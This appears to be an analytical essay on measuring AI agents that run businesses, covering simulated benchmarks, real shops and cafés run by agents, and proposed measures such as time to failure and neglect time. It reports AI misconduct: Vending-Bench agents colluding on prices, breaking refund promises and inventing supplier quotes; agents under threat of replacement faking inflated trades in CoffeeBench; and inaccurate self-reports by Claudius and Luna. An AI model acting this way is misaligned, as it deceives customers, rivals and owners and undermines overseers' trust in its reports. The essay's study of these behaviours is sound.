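All of these tests reduce months of decisions to an amount of money. Money is easy to measure, the agent can't earn it just by writing a convincing report, and bad decisions usually lose money eventually. But businesses in very different states can finish with the same balance.

Suppose one shop agent finds an excellent supplier in the first week and earns $60 a day for 100 days, then stops working and loses $2 a day in fees for the other 265 days. A second agent earns a steady $15 a day all year. The first finishes $5,470 ahead and the second $5,475 ahead, so their scores are nearly equal even though the first agent ran its shop for only 100 days.

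An agent that abandons its business almost immediately can end with a higher balance than one that works for weeks at a loss. Sonnet still had $476 in the run in which it sold nothing and wrote to the FBI, because it had paid only 12 days of fees. The average GPT-4o run finished with $335 after selling 258 items.

When an agent can reinvest its profits, the final balance also exaggerates differences in skill. In MerchantBench, the people multiplied their initial 3,000 yuan by about 73 and the best agents by about 20, so the agents finished with 27% of the people's assets. If growth had been constant, the people's money would have grown by 1.2% a day and the agents' by 0.8%, which means the agents' growth rate would have been about 70% of the people's. Growth in the simulation wasn't constant, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

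#### Conduct that raises the score

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 have instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and some models have followed them quite literally. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it. In the Arena version, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper competing quote to get a discount from a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

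In a real shop, these tactics could lead to fines or lost customers. If a simulation leaves out these costs, money made this way counts as good management. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the simulated year of online selling, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, increasing its starting money about 14-fold, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding fraud and at bargaining, and finished in the middle on earnings.

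An agent's conduct depends on its instructions as well as on the model. In CoffeeBench's main runs, where agents simply maximised profit, Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct. In a separate test, the researchers told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that both could record the sale. When another copy of Astra ran the rival firm, the two made such trades in all three runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

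Adding one sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped these inflated trades. A shop owner could easily do the same, but the agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost, which is honest but could still ruin the shop.

#### The last day

A fixed end date changes what a sensible agent should do well before the final week. Suppose refunding $15 to an unhappy customer keeps someone who brings in $5 of profit a month, so the refund pays for itself in three months. An agent scored at the end of December should stop giving such refunds at the end of September, while a shopkeeper who expects to be there next year should keep giving them all year.

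The strength of this effect depends on what the score includes. The first Vending-Bench counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, so holding stock at the end did not lower an agent's score. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money, so stock left on the last day adds nothing to the score. MerchantBench lets open orders finish and counts the money customers still owe. None of these scores counts what loyal customers or a good reputation with suppliers would be worth after the last day.

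In the best CEO-Bench runs, Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base early on, then collected what it could and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420 of 500 and still finished with $11.3 million. Sol's approach was nearly as good as Fable's for maximising cash by day 500, but it would leave the company's owner with a large bank balance and no business.

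Agents do respond to the date. On day 282 of a MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max recalled the wrong end date for the simulation, day 285, and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It detected the error only after day 285 had passed.

### What daily curves would add

*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A daily record can show when things went wrong. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in CEO-Bench, but its best final balance was about $33,000. From the final figure alone, a reader could not tell that the company had succeeded and then lost nearly everything, a problem that calls for a different remedy than never getting started.

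Daily curves would also distinguish the two invented shop agents. The first agent's balance rises for 100 days and then falls slowly, while the second's rises all year. If both continued at their year-end rates for another year, the first would lose $730 and the second would earn $5,475.

However, tracking cash isn't enough to understand how a simulated business is doing. One also has to follow its customers, stock and unpaid bills. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's company built up cash while it lost its customers. In the first Vending-Bench, the most profitable Sonnet run looked poor in cash because the agent kept ordering products when it already had plenty in storage.

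Shi and colleagues publish daily curves of assets and monthly figures for activity, products on offer and profit, which help readers interpret an agent's inactivity. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes was active in only 22% of 12-hour periods during its quietest month, yet it finished with more assets than any other combination. An agent that has found a good routine may not need to act in every period. Inactivity is more worrying when profit falls at the same time or complaints are waiting for an answer.

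Sufficiently detailed curves could supply the figures that the chain model lacks. If a supplier fails on day 90, researchers could count the days until the agent notices and the days until sales recover. Repeating this for many events like this would give a measured repair rate to replace the 90% assumed for the shop. Researchers could also reduce the effect of the last day by scoring the business on a date the agent doesn't expect, while it still has reason to look after its customers.

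## What happened when agents ran real shops and cafés

An agent running a real shop deals with real customers and suppliers, and bills keep arriving after a simulated year would have ended. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has put agents in charge of real businesses since 2025, first with Anthropic and then on its own.

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
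| Place and start | Anthropic's San Francisco office, 2025 | San Francisco, April 2026 | Stockholm, April 2026 |
| Agent | Claudius | Luna | Mona |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model |
| Starting budget | | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Main tools | Browser, customer and stock records, reminders | Company card, email, phone, security cameras, Slack | Email, Slack, supplier accounts |
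| Human help | Approving purchases, filling shelves, undoing bad deals | Lease, permits, payroll, shop work, final say on dismissal | Lease, making and serving coffee |
| Latest result | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 | About $60,000 left in September 2026 | Fewer than ten sales on most days in November 2026 |

### Project Vend

The first agent, Claudius, sold snacks and novelties from the lunchroom of Anthropic's office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it lost money in its first phase. It quoted low prices and delivery times it couldn't meet, gave discounts freely, and sold tungsten cubes, which staff often requested, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

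For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, revised instructions and better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, look up suppliers' prices in a browser, keep records of customers and orders, set itself reminders, and collect payment before ordering. It also worked with two other agents, one that designed merchandise and another, called Seymour Cash, that acted as chief executive.

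As the second phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business opened machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. Anthropic admits the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Several changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped most. Anthropic gives much of the credit to requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This made its prices higher and its waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals after months of doing so, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

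Seymour Cash, the chief executive, probably didn't help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

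Claudius also remained easy to fool. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked the machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

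Even the profitable weeks don't show that Claudius could manage alone. It had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

### Andon Market

Luna had much more freedom. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

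Andon Labs stayed closely involved. According to SFist, its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that people had helped with the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. The company is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend, but contacted its two new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. It also bought too many scented candles, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

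#### The money

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told reporters this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Soon afterwards, Observer reported Luna's estimate that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run, including $7,500 in rent, and took in $6,000 to $8,000. Sales would have had to roughly double to cover the costs.

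| 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|
| April | About $13,000 lost |
| Mid-August | $61,200 left |
| September | About $60,000 left |

The first row comes from bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, and the second from Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Between April and August, the shop lost around $7,000 a month, which is consistent with Luna's estimate. At that rate, the shop would run out of money in the first half of 2027, with nearly two years left on the lease.

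However, the reported costs may be incomplete. Luna's estimate leaves $6,800 a month after rent for all other costs. Two full-time workers paid $20 an hour would cost slightly more than that, not including the AI model or stock such as candles.

The September figure comes from an SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, who wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model. If so, the shop should be losing at least its entire rent every month, but its reported balance fell by only about $1,200 between mid-August and mid-September. Either the balance leaves out some costs or one of the reports is inexact. It seems certain that Andon Market loses money, but the amount is unclear.

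The same reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk couldn't sell a soda directly, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipop".

#### The late employee

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) adds that the lateness left the shop closed for hours and that the worker once went to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission.

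Luna responded to these incidents with warnings and extra training, as Stan reports, but took no contractual action for months. Eventually, Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Ynetnews reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and only later recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

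The case is better evidence about Luna's memory than about any readiness to fire people. Andon Labs had raised the issue, pointed to the rules and asked a rather leading question. Luna could apply the policy once it was in view, and Barmann reports that it followed the proper process for telling the employee and the other staff. But it had failed to add up 17 separate incidents and compare the total with a rule it had made. Software that counted late arrivals could have opened a ticket after the third one, and a scaffold that loaded the staff handbook at the start of every session would have kept the rule in view. Nijkamp and colleagues built a ten-day research agent that reread its standing decisions in this way.

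Luna then went too fast. It recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Ynetnews reports that he also blamed Luna's lenient management for the shop's losses, but the lateness can explain very little of them. The shop sold $6,000 to $8,000 a month, or at most about $270 a day. Even if every late arrival had cost it a full day's sales, the 17 late shifts would account for only about $4,500 of the nearly $40,000 loss.

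### The Stockholm café

Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, had a smaller budget and equally loose instructions. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

The AI agent did well at setting up the café. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that it also turned the lease into a prioritised task list, then hired two baristas after rejecting applicants without enough specialty coffee experience. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026).

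The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660, in its first 14 days. Some of this probably came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both, they made up 27% of it. The café was paid for the 300 coffees up front but would bear the cost of making them later.

By mid-May, sales had reached $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original $21,000 was left. Landymore blames the spending on needless supplies, which seems unlikely because Mona's list of urgent tasks included a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of the same budget, it accounts for most of the roughly $16,000 spent and shouldn't be counted as a trading loss.

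The café's later results are a better guide than its early ones. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. In its first two weeks, the café had averaged over 3,100 kronor a day. Ten purchases would have to average more than 310 kronor each to match that, so daily takings had probably fallen.

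One reason may be that the café had almost nothing to eat. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a November visit, quotes a barista who said Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer, after seeing unsold pastries thrown away. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, groups of office workers and families came in, asked for food and left.

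Cutting waste to zero is a bad goal for a café. Suppose a bun costs the café 12 kronor and sells for 40. Ordering one more is worthwhile if the chance of selling it is above 30% (12/40), even without counting any coffee sold with it. A manager who follows this rule will often throw buns away. Mona could see the wasted buns, but the sales records didn't include customers who left without buying anything.

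A smaller order might have been sensible in a quiet summer, but the display case was still empty in November. Andon Labs had apparently moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model by then, but that wasn't enough to bring the pastries back. In MerchantBench, the Opus 4.8 agent that kept removing products from its online shop made much the same mistake, and a false belief in its notes supported the removals.

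### Single mistakes and failures of upkeep

Some of the agents' mistakes were single bad decisions that they would probably have made even with complete records. Others happened because the agent lost track of its earlier decisions or never returned to them. Researchers could tell the two kinds apart by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same decision and all the relevant records. If the copy decided correctly, the original mistake came from poor upkeep of earlier decisions. Without such a test, classifying the mistakes takes some judgment.

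The onion contract was a single mistake, since it depended on a law the agents hadn't checked. Mona's egg order was probably a single mistake too. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Luna told NBC, in an interview relayed by Moneywise, why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. It emailed a correction within minutes.

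Mona's ordering of supplies looks more like a failure of upkeep. PYMNTS reports that it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Any one of those orders may have been reasonable, but placing all ten was not. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in the first two weeks and had to pay for emergency deliveries. For one of them, a barista had to give up part of his day off to meet the driver at five in the morning. On other days it ordered far too much bread. It could place an order, but it misjudged when to order and how much.

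The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves among Mona's purchases. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, blames the limited context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it. This plausibly explains the repeat purchases, and requiring Mona to read a stock list before each order might prevent them. It explains less well the missed deadlines, for which Mona needs an alarm, and the missing pastries, where Mona kept following a policy that should have lapsed.

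The unstaffed opening weekend could belong to either group. Luna may have made one incomplete plan, or it may have planned well and failed to notice that the schedule was empty.

Both Luna and Mona seemed better at setting up a business than at running it day to day. This could be because agents are better at bounded tasks, but it could also be because running a business gives them more chances to fail. An agent that gets 98% of tasks right has a 67% chance of completing 20 set-up tasks without a mistake, but almost no chance of completing a month of 300 tasks without one. Reporters would then have many more failures to write about from the running of the business, even if the agent's error rate never changed. Still, Mona's five missed deadlines in 14 days seem too many for this explanation. If there was one deadline a day, Mona missed 36% of them.

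Robots in a different operator's test also struggled with upkeep. In November 2026, the Chinese company AGIBOT had six humanoid robots staff a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They completed 1,730 tasks, according to G4Food's *Roboți umanoizi testați 24 de ore într-un magazin din China* (2026), but the shelf-stocking robot didn't consistently fill gaps as products sold. After a full bin blocked its usual route, the cleaning robot wandered out of the shop and couldn't get back to its starting position. Poor sight or movement may have contributed to these failures, so they are weak evidence about an agent that manages a shop through software.

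### What one shop can show

A single case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. When Luna lost its handbook, it showed that an agent can fail to remember even rules it wrote itself. Single cases also show where agents needed rescuing, sometimes by people outside the research team. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Slashdot quotes, a clerk at Andon Market called the job "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instruction to check something in the back because it would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Still, he thought Luna was a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

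But we can't tell from a few cases how often agents fail. Andon Market and the café both lost money. Even if they were a random sample of all the businesses that agents might run, the 95% confidence interval for the share that lose money would be 16% to 100%. They aren't a random sample, because one company chose the cities, the leases and the models.

They also can't show whether a person would have done better. Andon Market's rent alone takes up nearly all its sales, so a human manager might have lost money there too. In MerchantBench, people and agents could run identical online shops, but there is only one Andon Market. If Luna and a person took turns managing it, each would inherit the other's stock and customers, which would skew the comparison. Randomly assigning managers to several similar shops would be a fairer test, but much more expensive.

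The models running the agents also change during the experiments. Claudius went through three models, Mona has changed models too, and Andon Labs plans to give Luna new ones as they come out. This is a sensible way to run a business, but it means the results come from a series of agents, each inheriting the previous one's stock and records. If Andon Market becomes profitable next year, the reason could be a better model or that more customers know its opening hours.

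Publicity makes the results even harder to interpret. Andon Market's home page advertises its coverage in the New York Times, and Barmann says the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. Reporters and curious visitors may buy things that ordinary neighbours wouldn't, which could partly explain the café's strong start.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its aim, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, is "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and in September it released a preview of Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business over to an agent. The company has reasons to publicise both successes, which help to sell such a product, and funny failures, which attract attention. An uneventful week with no profit is the least likely to reach a newspaper. Co-founder Axel Backlund complained to Observer that focusing on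 failures hides how capable the agents are. He may be right, but most of the published successes also come from his company.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much people helped. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and to consult a human "Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was uncertain. Luna wrote this after someone had asked for logs separating its decisions from those made by people, and gave a few examples from that week. Luna has also written confidently about tea it doesn't sell, so its account of its own independence is weak evidence. A dated log of every correction, including the instructions that clerks quietly ignored, would show how long the shop can go between interventions.

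## What a horizon for a role without an endpoint could mean

The length of time a shop can run without help is one possible role horizon, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of actions needed to complete it, so work that is never complete has no horizon by their definition.

To define a horizon for ongoing work, we have to specify which event ends the measured period, and the length of the horizon depends heavily on that choice. The invented shop agent does ten tasks a day and gets 98% of them right, and someone fixes 90% of its mistakes. Its risk of making a mistake never changes, but it has at least four horizons, depending on which event is used.

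| What stops the clock | How often it happens | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | 0.2 a day | 3.4 days (median) |
| First lasting fault | 0.02 a day | 35 days (median) |
| Fifth lasting fault | 0.02 lasting faults a day | 250 days (average) |
| Ruinous mistake | One task in 10,000 | 1.9 years (median) |

The longest of these horizons is about 200 times the shortest. The horizons also depend on how busy the shop is. With 20 tasks a day, every horizon would halve, although the agent would be no worse at any task. It therefore helps to count tasks as well as days. This agent has an even chance of doing 346 tasks before its first lasting fault.

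### The longest task in the role

In the 1950s, Elliott Jaques, a psychologist who advised the British metal-parts firm Glacier Metals, worked on a similar problem with human jobs. The firm kept having disputes about pay, and Jaques wanted one measure of how much responsibility each job carried. He couldn't measure a worker's judgment directly, so he measured how long the manager left it unchecked, which he called the time-span of discretion.

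Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, describe the method and report on their own trials of it in Californian factories. A task's time-span runs from the day the manager assigns it to the day the manager wants it finished. The time-span of the role is that of its longest task:

*T* = max (*dᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

Here *aᵢ* is the date the manager assigns task *i*, and *dᵢ* is the date it is due. For people with several tasks at once, Jaques counted only those due later than all the tasks before them. The data come from interviews with the manager. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about Requisite Organization*, written by advocates of the method, describes the result as how long a manager trusts an employee to work without further supervision.

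Suppose the shop's owner wants each month's invoices matched within a week, and in September asks the agent to sell all the Christmas stock by early January. The role then has a time-span of about four months. If the owner also asks the agent to prepare for a lease renewal in two years, the time-span becomes two years, even though the agent is no better and its daily work has hardly changed.

Laner and colleagues found the same problem in one of Jaques's own examples, a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years. These tasks involved planning, new equipment and extensions to the site, rather than running the plant. In similar roles, they found that tasks in running a plant took at most a year and a half. An interview that missed the occasional project work would therefore cut the manager's time-span by 70%. They also object more generally to a measure that rests on a single extreme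 value.

Ongoing duties fit the method badly. The managers in the trials tended to think of their subordinates' work as a continuous flow that needed occasional attention. When asked to list tasks, they gave answers like "to sell our product". Laner and colleagues don't accept this as a task, even if the salesperson reports every three months, because it doesn't say what the salesperson has to achieve. A duty to act whenever something happens has to be broken into separate cases. At a car dealership, each repair becomes a task when the customer agrees to it. The method therefore measures the bounded tasks inside a role and leaves out the responsibility that connects them.

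Time-span also describes the job rather than the worker. An owner can give an agent a two-year task without any evidence that the agent can do it. We can't compare time-spans with METR's time horizons either, because Jaques counted calendar time and METR counts working time. Preparing for the lease renewal might take 40 hours of work spread over two years.

An earlier version of Jaques's method may be more useful for AI agents. It measured how long slightly poor work would take to add up to something the manager noticed. In one of his examples, a manager expected a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. A clerk who checked 28 or 29 would be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks, and the manager might notice only then. A shop owner deciding how often to check on an agent would want to know how long slightly poor work could go unnoticed.

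One of Laner's co-authors suggested measuring a role by resources instead of time. A role's responsibility would then be the value of everything a person can commit before somebody checks, including staff time, equipment and supplies. For a shop agent that can spend $500 a day between weekly reviews, the purchases alone would come to $3,500. This measures how much the owner has at stake rather than how long the agent stays competent, but it is easy to calculate and limit.

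### Time to the first lasting failure

Engineers often test machines until they break and report the typical time to failure. Adapted to a role, the clock starts when the agent takes over and stops at the first fault that nobody repairs. If the risk is a constant *r* per day, the median time is

*T* = ln 2 / *r*

With 0.02 lasting faults a day, the shop agent's horizon is 35 days.

Researchers need a dated record of faults from many runs. Some runs will end without a failure because the money runs out or the owner switches to a newer model. Leaving these runs out makes agents look worse than they are. Suppose researchers watch five shops for 60 days. Three have their first lasting fault on days 12, 31 and 50, and two have none. The average time to failure in the first three shops is 31 days, but this ignores the two best runs. A better estimate divides the number of failures by the total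 time the shops ran before failing:

*r* = 3 / (12 + 31 + 50 + 60 + 60) ≈ 0.014 a day

The median is then about 49 days. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 240 days.

The main weakness is that somebody has to decide which faults are lasting and when they began. One example is the agent in the study by Wang and colleagues that renamed itself Alex Turner. Nothing crashed, and the run went on for 22 minutes. One could date the failure to the change of name, to the message the agent then sent to the wrong person, or to the end of the run, and each choice would give a quite different horizon.

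Counting steps instead of minutes can make the measurement worse, because an error-prone agent could appear to last longer than a competent one. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run often reflects errors.

This measure also treats all lasting faults alike. A forgotten $5 credit ends the measured time just as the loss of the main supplier does. Measuring the time until the fifth lasting fault makes the result less sensitive to one trivial mistake, but the choice of five is arbitrary. Weighting faults by cost would be better if someone could estimate the costs.

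### Time between needed interventions

Robot designers have a published measure that comes closer to what a shop owner wants to know. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time as the time its user can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum:

*NT* = the first *t* at which *E*(*t*) < *E*_min

*E*(*t*) is the robot's effectiveness at time *t* after the user last attended to it. For example, a simple robot might travel in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches a rock or a tree, then stop and wait.

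Neglect time doesn't need an endpoint. Olsen and Goodrich note that the robot's neglect time would stay the same if its world grew to include thousands of rocks and trees, as long as the obstacles were equally dense. Similarly, a shop agent's neglect time depends on how often trouble arises, not on how many years the shop stays open.

They suggest two ways to measure neglect time. Researchers can put a robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it keeps making acceptable progress. Or they can watch people use it and stop timing when performance drops too low or the user gives a new instruction. The second method catches problems the robot can't detect, such as heading into a dead end, but it depends on the user's trust. A nervous user steps in early, which makes the robot look less capable.

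If a person has to deal with every fault in the invented shop, the average time between interventions is five days and the median is 3.4 days. The longest interval is a poor measure because it grows with the length of the study. If interventions come at random, the longest gap averages about 12 days in a one-month study and 24 days in a one-year study of the same agent.

It is also hard to tell which interventions were needed. In Anthropic's records, for example, some users interrupted an agent because they already had what they wanted. In a simulation, researchers could ignore a random half of the agent's requests for help and see how often performance fell below the minimum. The owner of a real shop would have to accept some avoidable losses to run the same test.

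An agent can lengthen its neglect time by doing less. Olsen and Goodrich's robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle if it drives more slowly. A shop agent could likewise go longer without help by never trying new products. The minimum standard has to be high enough to rule this out.

Even a real improvement in neglect time may not save the owner any work. Olsen and Goodrich calculate the share of a user's time that a robot demands as

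*RAD* = *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*)

where *IE* is the effort each interaction takes, roughly its length in time. Suppose one shop agent needs half an hour of the owner's time after every 40 hours of running. It demands 0.5/40.5, or 1.2%, of the owner's attention. A newer agent runs for 80 hours, but its problems take two hours to sort out, so it demands 2/82, or 2.4%. Its neglect time has doubled, but so has the demand on the owner. Thomas Kwa of METR expects something like this to happen as agents improve. He thinks an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each of which takes more human labour to put right.

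Owners may not reliably report how much attention they pay to the shop. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measure neglect tolerance by giving the operator a second task. The equivalent for a shop would be to measure how much other work the owner finishes in a week.

### When people overtake the agent

According to METR (2026), agents tend to beat people when both have small budgets and to fall behind when both have large ones. RE-Bench's machine-learning research problems showed this pattern in 2024. METR has now turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget *x* at which an agent and a person make the same improvement:

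*A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*)

To find it, researchers need to know how much an agent improves the result at each level of spending and what the same improvement would cost with human labour.

METR's first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors told METR they spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8%. From this and a language model's estimates for other contributions, METR concluded that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

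METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, which also had to cover computing for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR also recalculated the results for the best two models using different assumptions about human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
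|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The highest value is more than METR let any run spend, so it presumably depends on the assumption that further spending would have gained the agent nothing. The improvement at the crossing point, which is the horizon divided by the human cost, is steadier in part of the range. For Opus 4.8, it is about 1.3% in the middle row and 1.4% in the last, but only 0.12% in the first.

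The results also depend on what counts as an improvement. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. METR left this out of the table.

#### Why agents get stuck

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the crossing by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the low apples, while a person can reach them all. The share of apples left is

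*λ* e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

Here *λ* is the share within the robot's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them five times as fast per dollar as a person, with *r*_A at 0.5 and *r*_H at 0.1 per $1,000. If each works alone, the person overtakes the robot once each has cost about $4,400, when both have picked 36% of the apples. Even if the robot found every apple within its reach instantly, the person would overtake it at about $5,100. So a cheaper or faster agent gains little unless it can also reach higher. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading agents do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what people would cost. In the apple model, even a price advantage that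 large wouldn't let an agent replace a person on a big project.

Running the agent twice doesn't help much, because few easy gains remain after the first run. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that an agent's horizon depends on where it starts, so an agent will look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

#### From a budget to a number of days

Expenditure horizons are a published proposal for optimization problems and need some adaptation to apply to a role. The apple tree has a fixed stock of apples, whereas a shop has new work every day. Cunningham and Shetty contrast their model with ones in which new tasks arrive each period. For a shop, it makes more sense to ask how many days pass before a person does better than the AI.

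Suppose a human manager makes a profit of $20 a day after wages, and an agent starts at $30 because it costs less. But each of the agent's lasting faults reduces profit by $2 a day from then on. With 0.02 lasting faults a day, the agent's expected profit falls by four cents each day:

*A*(*t*) = 30 − 0.04*t*

The person's daily profit overtakes the agent's on day 250, after an average of five lasting faults. But the agent earned more per day at first, so its total profit stays ahead until day 500. An owner who already employs the agent might care about day 250, when replacing it becomes worthwhile. An owner choosing between them for a two-year lease might care more about day 500.

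The curves might also never cross, in which case the agent would have no horizon in METR's terms. For example, if somebody repaired all the lasting faults every six months, the agent's expected daily profit would fall from $30 to about $22.70 before each repair and then return to $30.

### A share of a human manager's performance

The owner might not need the agent to match a person at all times. A further adaptation combines the robot designers' minimum standard with a human baseline. The horizon is the time until the agent's performance falls below a chosen share *q* of a human manager's:

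*T* = the first *t* at which *A*(*t*) < *q* × *H*(*t*)

For the shop with declining profit, the horizon is 250 days if *q* is 100%, 350 days if it is 80% and 500 days if it is 50%. The owner has to choose *q*, but this is an advantage over counting faults, because owners know more about the profit they need than about the number of faults they can accept.

The data would come from people and agents running similar shops, as in MerchantBench, where people finished the simulated year with about 3.7 times the assets of the best agents. If that ratio had grown by the same percentage each month, the best agents would have fallen below 80% of the people's assets after about two months, and below half after six and a half. The actual growth wasn't steady, so the daily curves would give different dates.

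Ordinary swings in profit can end the measured horizon much too early. Suppose the shop's weekly profit typically varies by $200 for reasons unrelated to the manager. The agent starts at an expected $210 a week, and 80% of the human manager's profit is $112. The agent's profit has about a 31% chance of falling below that threshold in the first week, and more than a 75% chance of doing so at least once in the first month. Averaging profit over 12 weeks would avoid most of these false alarms, but a real decline would take longer to detect.

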